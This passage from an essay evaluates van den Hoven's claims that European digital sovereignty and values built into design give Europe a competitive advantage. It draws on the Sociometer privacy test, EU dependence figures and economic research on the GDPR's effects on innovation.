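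The last level is Europe's position among world powers. Their examples are the EU's laws on digital services and markets, then in preparation, and GAIA-X, a project to develop European data infrastructure to counter the dominance of global technology companies. They warn that the levels can conflict. In a pandemic, for instance, individual control over health data can be counterproductive unless Europe as a whole also has some control over its infrastructure.

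### Phone records and city traffic

Both papers draw on SoBigData++, a European research project with over thirty institutions in thirteen countries. One part uses data on people's movements to help cities plan transport and other services. The 2024 paper gives details of the Sociometer, a tool that estimates how many residents, commuters and visitors an area has.

Phone companies already record the time of each call and the antenna that handled it for billing. For the Sociometer, the company reduces these records to a profile showing whether each person was in an area in the morning, afternoon or night, on weekdays or at weekends. A resident may call at any of these times. A commuter is absent at night and at weekends, and a visitor's profile resembles a resident's but covers only a few hours or days.

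The profiles carry no names, but someone who knows enough about your calls could still pick out yours. Before the data leaves the company, a program therefore simulates an attacker who knows every call the target made in the area over a certain period. If 20 people fit what the attacker knows, the risk of identification is 1 in 20, or 0.05. Van den Hoven and colleagues report these results for an Italian municipality:

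- With one week of calls, the risk was below 0.05 for 95 per cent of people.
- With two weeks, 10 per cent of people had a risk above 0.2, which means that fewer than five profiles fitted.
- With three weeks, 35 per cent did.
- With four weeks, 60 per cent of people still had a risk below 0.05.

They call the risk relatively low. That is fair if an attacker has one week of calls, but it understates the risk if the attacker has three. If the risk is too high, the company can group similar profiles and merge the groups until each person is hidden among enough others.

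This is a good moral specification, with a norm, a requirement and a test. But it gives callers no sovereignty, because the phone company, as the "data owner", decides whether the protection is good enough. Two other ideas from the 2021 paper could give callers a say.

The first is data altruism, in which people voluntarily share their data for a purpose of general interest. The EU's Data Governance Act, which was a proposal in 2021 and became law in 2022, provides a framework for this and for intermediaries that handle the sharing. A Sociometer based on data altruism would use only the records of callers who had agreed. Its results could be less accurate because volunteers may travel differently from everyone else, and a city that relied on those results to plan its night buses could get the routes wrong.

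The second is decentralised processing, which moves the calculation to the user's own device. Your phone could calculate whether you are a commuter and send only the answer. For more complicated tasks, federated learning lets each device train a model on its own data and share only the resulting adjustments, so no company needs to collect everyone's movements in one place.

Both ideas fail if people do not take part. Van den Hoven and colleagues point to the contact-tracing apps, most of which protected privacy but could only give users bad news. They recommend "co-utile" protocols, whose rules make cooperation each participant's best option. For example, a city might give contributors live information about crowded trains.

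### Does European control produce European values?

None of these safeguards depends on who owns the system. An American company could run the Sociometer with the same test and thresholds. Google and Apple adopted privacy-preserving contact-tracing protocols that academics had developed.

European control does not guarantee the right values either. The Dutch research organisation TNO makes this point in *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026). It says that recent plans, such as the EuroStack initiative and a Dutch national AI plan, call for AI "according to European values" without explaining how designers should secure those values. It also asks how Europe can embed its values in technology while calls grow to relax the rules that protect them. Van den Hoven's main example, the Dutch smart meter, supports TNO. Dutch ministers and grid operators planned the meter under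 Dutch law, but it took the senators' refusal to get a version that respected privacy in the home.

Russia is the extreme example of how sovereignty lets a government carry out its own choices, whatever they are. In its 2019 AI strategy, the government promises both human rights and technological sovereignty, according to the 2024 comparison. But the European Court of Human Rights had already found in 2015 that Russian communications law violated the right to privacy, and the state has since used its growing control of the internet for censorship.

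The better argument for European control is that dependence can stop Europe from acting on its values. TNO mentions the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whose chief prosecutor lost access to Microsoft services because of American sanctions. Moral requirements built into the software would not have prevented that, but a European supplier, or a foreign one that the court could replace quickly, might have.

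### How dependent Europe is

Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, give figures for this dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for about 65 to 70 per cent of European cloud infrastructure, and that concentration has increased over the past five years. The EU invests about 2.2 per cent of its GDP in research and development, compared with 3.5 per cent in the United States and 4.9 per cent in South Korea. Its share of AI patents fell relative to both the United States and China between 2018 and 2023.

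The three researchers, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguish present sovereignty, or securing the technology Europe already uses, from future sovereignty, or developing technology that does not yet exist. They fear that Europe will spend its money catching up on outdated technology, and would rather it invest in fields whose direction is still open, such as scientific AI, quantum technology and fusion. They also propose a "virtual export restriction", which would require research teams seeking public money to show how their systems could work without a key foreign model, chip supply or source of computing power.

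Ballesteros and colleagues do not discuss values, but their distinction is more useful to van den Hoven than a European copy of Facebook would be. His method works best before a technology is established, which is also when they think investment achieves most. This leaves regulators, and perhaps public alternatives on the scale of Barcelona's, to address his complaint about existing platforms.

European governments have meanwhile adopted the language of sovereignty, in a moderate form that includes choosing whom to depend on. All EU member states signed a non-binding *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* in November 2025, according to MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025). They rejected self-sufficiency as neither realistic nor desirable and made the ability to act their goal. Bracy's *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening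 keynote session* (2026) describes a growing shift from regulating AI towards sovereignty, as the Commission presented a package on chips, cloud services and AI infrastructure. The EU then joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on supply chains for chips and AI, to reduce its strategic dependencies, as CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* reports.

The EGE and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors addressed the subject on 16 November 2026 in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission called the collaboration an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Van den Hoven was a member of the EGE in June and probably still was in November. If the Commission extended his membership along with the chair's in February 2025, it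 runs until 2028. But the statement, like the EGE's earlier texts, is not evidence of his own views.

The two groups want Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty and reduce strategic dependencies, mainly so that it can test and regulate AI without relying on the firms and foreign organisations behind it. They also want the EU to enforce the AI Act and stay vigilant under external pressure. They ask for less than van den Hoven does, since Europe could test American models rigorously without building its own. But it would still need American companies to offer those models in Europe, and a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that could drive those companies out if Europe has no good alternative.

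## Whether values give Europe a competitive advantage

Van den Hoven's fifth premise is that Europe will prosper by building its values into technology. He has defended versions of this claim since 2017, some considerably stronger than others.

### From head start to "no obstacle"

Van den Hoven made his most specific case for a competitive advantage in the 2017 chapter. He argued that long attention to data protection had made Europe a "cradle" of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while limiting what it reveals about individuals. He said that users elsewhere were beginning to want such products, which gave Europe a competitive advantage and was making it an important commercial player in this branch of the industry. He gave no sales figures and named no companies. His commercial example is an American failure, the Glass spectacles that Google tested in 2014. Google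 stopped the project in 2015, after the public objected to wearers who could photograph people unnoticed. Neglecting values can evidently be expensive, but Europeans are not obviously better at avoiding this, since the rejected smart meter and patient record were Dutch.

By July 2019 van den Hoven had extended the claim from one branch of the industry to innovation in general. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, he answered complaints that America and China were overtaking Europe with "We are not lagging behind; we are in the lead." His reason was that ethical values would make the difference in the future, but that is a forecast and cannot show that Europe was already in the lead.

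In *Nederland, pak die kans met kunstmatige intelligentie*, a February 2020 op-ed in de Volkskrant, Hoos, Verheij and van den Hoven (2020) described Europe's binding treaties on fundamental rights as a catalyst for lasting prosperity. But most of the piece is about money. The three professors urged the Dutch government to fund the national AI research agenda without delay and to bid for a European AI centre that the Commission was planning, before the best researchers left for other countries. Their urgency suggests that the Netherlands was not already in the lead.

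In 2021 Van den Hoven and colleagues made the claim conditional. They wrote that an "IT made in Europe" seal might come to stand for ethical technology if European universities and companies took the opportunity to develop it. They admitted that privacy tools require skills and investment and may bring no immediate economic advantage.

The 2024 comparison of digital powers contains the boldest claim and the most concessions. Van den Hoven and colleagues call strong regulation "not an obstacle to innovation but rather the best way to its fulfilment", citing the EGE's 2021 statement, for which van den Hoven was the rapporteur. Yet their table on the EU lists scarce European technology, a fragmented market and legal constraints that may hamper innovation. They conclude that the European model has "a problem of incentives" and that the EU must stop lagging behind the other main blocs. This conclusion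 contradicts the 2019 claim, but the 2024 paper has nine other authors and the change of view may be theirs.

These texts don't distinguish between four ways values might give Europe a competitive advantage, each of which needs separate evidence. Buyers may prefer trustworthy products, strict rules may create a market for new techniques, EU rules may spread abroad, and trust may improve the institutions that growth depends on.

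### What buyers choose

If values help sell products, people who compare similar products should pay more for the one that protects them better, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Daniel Castro, in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* (2019), cited a survey in which 19 per cent of Americans said they would pay more for a smart toaster certified as "ethical by design". He added that only 12 per cent of people who distrust the internet use tools such as virtual private networks to protect their data. Castro directs the think tank behind the survey, and a toaster is a poor test because few people worry that one will harm them. Nineteen per cent of buyers could also sustain a respectable niche, although people tend to pay less in shops than they say they would in surveys.

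*Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the economic research by Martin and von Grafenstein, includes better evidence. After the GDPR took effect, a well-known company had to ask its customers again for permission to use their data. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57 to 72 per cent, and sales went up. Only 4.7 per cent allowed the company to track their location, and 3.5 per cent let it share data with others. People seem to care about privacy when they can refuse without penalty, and they share more data with a firm they know. This supports the prediction in the 2021 paper that trust produces better data, though a newcomer with a European seal would lack the company's long relationships with its customers.

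Corporate buyers of AI are a harder test of whether values give Europe an advantage. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. The companies chose them because the models cost little, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They did so despite the rivalry between the US and China. A company that can adapt a model also gains some control over it. Van den Hoven would count that control as a value, but here Chinese developers provided it.

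The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Western governments have already restricted Huawei's telecommunications equipment over suspicions of Chinese state control. Governments can thus create demand for trustworthy technology where private buyers do not, so a European seal would probably do better in public procurement than in shops.

### A market for privacy technology

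The idea behind the 2017 claim is what economists call the Porter hypothesis, that well-designed rules push firms to innovate and the gains offset some or all of the cost. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reports that researchers have found some support for the weak version, that rules lead firms to innovate. The strong version, that firms end up more competitive, remains in dispute. Van den Hoven's claim requires the strong version to be true and the firms that benefit to be European.

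Tomić and Dragičević looked for the effect in applications to the European Patent Office. They compared 2015–17 with 2019–22 in two patent classes where privacy technology is concentrated, computer security and cryptography. Applications from the EU grew by 22.6 per cent and those from the United States by 47.4 per cent. But among patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which they treat as a sign of quality, EU growth was 70.9 per cent and US growth 44.2 per cent. This is encouraging for van den Hoven, but the criterion may measure international collaboration as much as quality, and much work on computer security is unrelated to the GDPR.

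Sales are less encouraging. Martin and von Grafenstein trace a new compliance software industry directly to the GDPR, including several companies valued at over a billion dollars, but American firms dominate it. The GDPR created demand in North America too, while European startups faced a fragmented market, limited demand at home and weak venture capital. Except for synthetic data, more advanced techniques such as computing on encrypted data have struggled commercially.

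The rules may also weaken the demand they are supposed to create. According to The Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a company that processes data entirely on the user's device may still have to go through cumbersome consent procedures, so it has less reason to pay for the technique. But if those procedures were relaxed, firms could use privacy technology as an excuse to collect more data without asking. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, find that such tools often protect privacy less than their makers promise, especially when the makers reduce privacy to confidentiality. Their two cases are Apple's proposal to detect illegal images on users' own devices and Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for advertising cookies. A regulator who wanted to reward good techniques would first need a way to recognise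 them, which moral specs are meant to provide.

### What the GDPR cost

Gains in one sector would not amount to an advantage if the same rules held back the rest of the economy. Economists usually test for this by comparing changes in Europe after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 with changes elsewhere. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains that this comparison is unusually difficult because the GDPR also binds foreign firms that serve Europeans. Few places are therefore unaffected enough to serve as a control group.

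The largest estimated losses are in venture capital. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that European technology ventures closed fewer deals and raised less money than American and other ventures once the GDPR applied. The effects were greatest for new firms, data-related firms and those selling to consumers. Martin and von Grafenstein report estimates from this line of research of 22 to 25 per cent fewer deals a month and an average deal up to 33.8 per cent smaller. These losses are relative to American and earlier trends, and European venture investment itself kept growing until 2021. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a follow-up using data from 2014 to 2019, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors had pulled back from the EU and favoured ventures closer to home. European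 startups may therefore have lost American contacts and advice as well as money.

A well-known result on apps is less reliable. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. Economists shared the abstract through posts such as Marginal Revolution's *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). The true loss is probably well below a third. Martin and von Grafenstein note that Google was purging low-quality apps and changing its review process around that time. Apple's store had no comparable loss. Still, the law did some damage. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* describes a survey of 650 German Android developers in which one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and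 costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch one.

Johnson reports that small firms bore more of the burden than large ones and that the market for data vendors became more concentrated. This is awkward for van den Hoven, who wants to reduce the power of large technology companies.

In a 2019 German survey by the research institute ZEW, 35 per cent of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, 40 per cent reported no effect and fewer than 5 per cent said it had helped. The share reporting a benefit was highest in information and telecommunication services, at 15 per cent, according to ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, but about 35 per cent of firms in that sector reported harm. Researchers who analysed firms' sales figures found a small shift from radical to incremental innovation. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 per cent,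 and sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 per cent.

Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has significantly harmed European innovation on balance, though most of the measured effects are small and few studies look past 2021. By contrast, Tomić and Dragičević, who analysed 33 countries, attribute only 1.7 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation in general. They attribute 51 per cent to fragmented capital markets and 48 per cent to the mix of industries. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent. However, they measure regulation with an OECD index of product market rules, which is a poor stand-in for data protection.

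Both results can be true, because the GDPR may have hurt many young firms without explaining much of Europe's lag. Together they are consistent with a modest version of the 2024 claim, in which strong regulation is only a minor obstacle. They don't support the stronger claim that regulation is the best route to innovation.

### When the rules spread

According to the economics newsletter Silicon Continent, the law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. The effect gives Europe a competitive advantage only if foreigners adopt EU rules and European companies gain as a result.

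The first half has good support. Dozens of countries have passed privacy laws since the GDPR, including Brazil, India and China. Johnson also reports that some firms apply their GDPR procedures worldwide, and that foreign firms serving Europeans sometimes comply better than European ones. One reason may be that regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its global revenue.

This is a success for van den Hoven's moral aims, since people outside Europe get better protection. It is less useful to European companies, because they can't stand out by following rules that their competitors also follow. They could still profit by mastering the rules first, but almost 80 per cent of German companies had not fully implemented the GDPR six years after it took effect. Technical standards are a more promising route. Van den Hoven and his co-authors point out in the 2024 paper that a standard can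 favour the companies or countries whose methods it adopts. They also wonder whether China published its ethical principles for AI partly to make Chinese products acceptable in the West. If so, foreign competitors have learned from European demands how to win European customers.

### Trust, growth and China

The broadest argument, made in the 2021 paper by van den Hoven and his co-authors, is that trust and good institutions are key to the success of nations. They cite Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012), a history of how institutions shape prosperity. Extending this argument to digital ethics would require showing that data protection raises trust and that the added trust raises growth. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR had increased trust, and it concluded that it had not. They add that people routinely use services from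 companies they distrust, and that America and China are probably less trusting than Europe but more technologically advanced.

In 2024, Van den Hoven and his co-authors conceded that party rule and mass surveillance have not hindered China's technological progress or economic growth. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that growth under such institutions can be fast but will not last. Fourteen years after their book, Chinese companies make the best open-weight AI models, though the book's argument is about longer periods. Even if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, Europe may have to wait decades for its advantage, and companies that need investors now cannot wait that long.

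### Ethics without capability

Castro mainly objected that ethics cannot replace performance. He thought that AI companies would compete on accuracy, safety and reliability, and that Europe would be left behind if it neglected these for something as nebulous as ethics. The disagreement is partly about what the word "ethics" covers, since van den Hoven counts safety among the moral values that designers should build in, and Hoos and colleagues wanted rules on technical reliability.

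Castro also denied that Europeans were especially good at ethical AI. At a leading 2018 conference on fairness and transparency in machine learning, 85 per cent of the authors were American and 5 per cent European, although it took place in Stockholm. One conference is a small sample, and it covers academic papers rather than products. Still, people on any continent can develop expertise in values, and both the United States and China had published AI principles.

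The 2020 op-ed, which appeared some months after Castro's article, partly answers him because it calls for capability as well as ethics. Tomić and Dragičević provide some evidence for combining the two. The EU adopted the GDPR without a matching industrial policy, but it backed the European Green Deal with large public investment. Green patent applications from the EU then grew by 20.2 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for the United States. The investment may explain this growth even if the rules had no effect. Tomić and Dragičević also found that EU patents in AI grew faster than American ones, but their "after" period is 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, so compliance with the act cannot be the cause.

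Investment has not yet given Europe the lead hoped for in the op-ed. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Europe's remaining hope is that buyers will accept a somewhat weaker model in return for better safeguards, and the House chairs' report suggests that many companies would also want it to be cheap.

### When ethics is a label

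A "made in Europe" seal is valuable only if buyers can trust it. In *Waardengedreven AI*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2025) argues that scientists who profit from the AI hype without naming its harms are engaging in a form of whitewashing rather than "value-driven AI". She is writing about the field as a whole and does not mention van den Hoven. He acknowledged the problem in 2022, telling Delta that the ethics committees of companies and governments may be "ethics washing, a marketing ploy", though some are genuine.

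Ethics washing is also an economic problem for his programme. If customers cannot tell a careful company from one that only advertises itself as careful, the careful company has higher costs and the same label. The remedy is to tie the seal to requirements that an outsider can check. Europe already has something similar in the CE mark, which makers of medical apps, for instance, need before they can sell them in the EU. But American and Chinese manufacturers can obtain the CE mark too. A seal that certifies good conduct has to be open to any company that behaves well, wherever it is based.

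### Leading by rules after the Digital Omnibus

In 2020 Hoos and colleagues expected Europe to lead on AI regulation, with rules on human oversight, reliability and liability, and so help steer the technology. The Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

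The delay hurts the companies that van den Hoven would most like to reward. A firm that prepared early has paid for documentation and oversight that its competitors can put off for another year or more, and developers of compliance tools have to wait for customers. Tomić and Dragičević argue that inventors respond more to signals of political commitment that build up over years than to the day a law takes effect. If they are right, a visible retreat could discourage investment even beyond the new dates, although the duties remain law. The EU has not retreated everywhere, since the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people.

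There is also a good case for waiting. Companies need technical standards to know what the AI Act requires of them, and a survey reported in the 2024 paper found that none of 22 AI standards covered all the requirements in the draft act. Enforcing the duties without adequate standards might have left firms unsure what they were allowed to do, as the GDPR's broad principles did for many firms. If the EU spends the extra time on precise, testable standards, other countries could find its rules easier to copy.

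Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about what should happen to the GDPR, which the wider Omnibus package also proposed to change. Martin wants legislators to lower its substantive requirements so that companies can collect and share more data. Von Grafenstein thinks the law is flexible enough in most respects and that legal uncertainty causes most of the harm. Van den Hoven's economic case depends heavily on von Grafenstein being right, because moral specs can make a strict rule clearer but not less strict.
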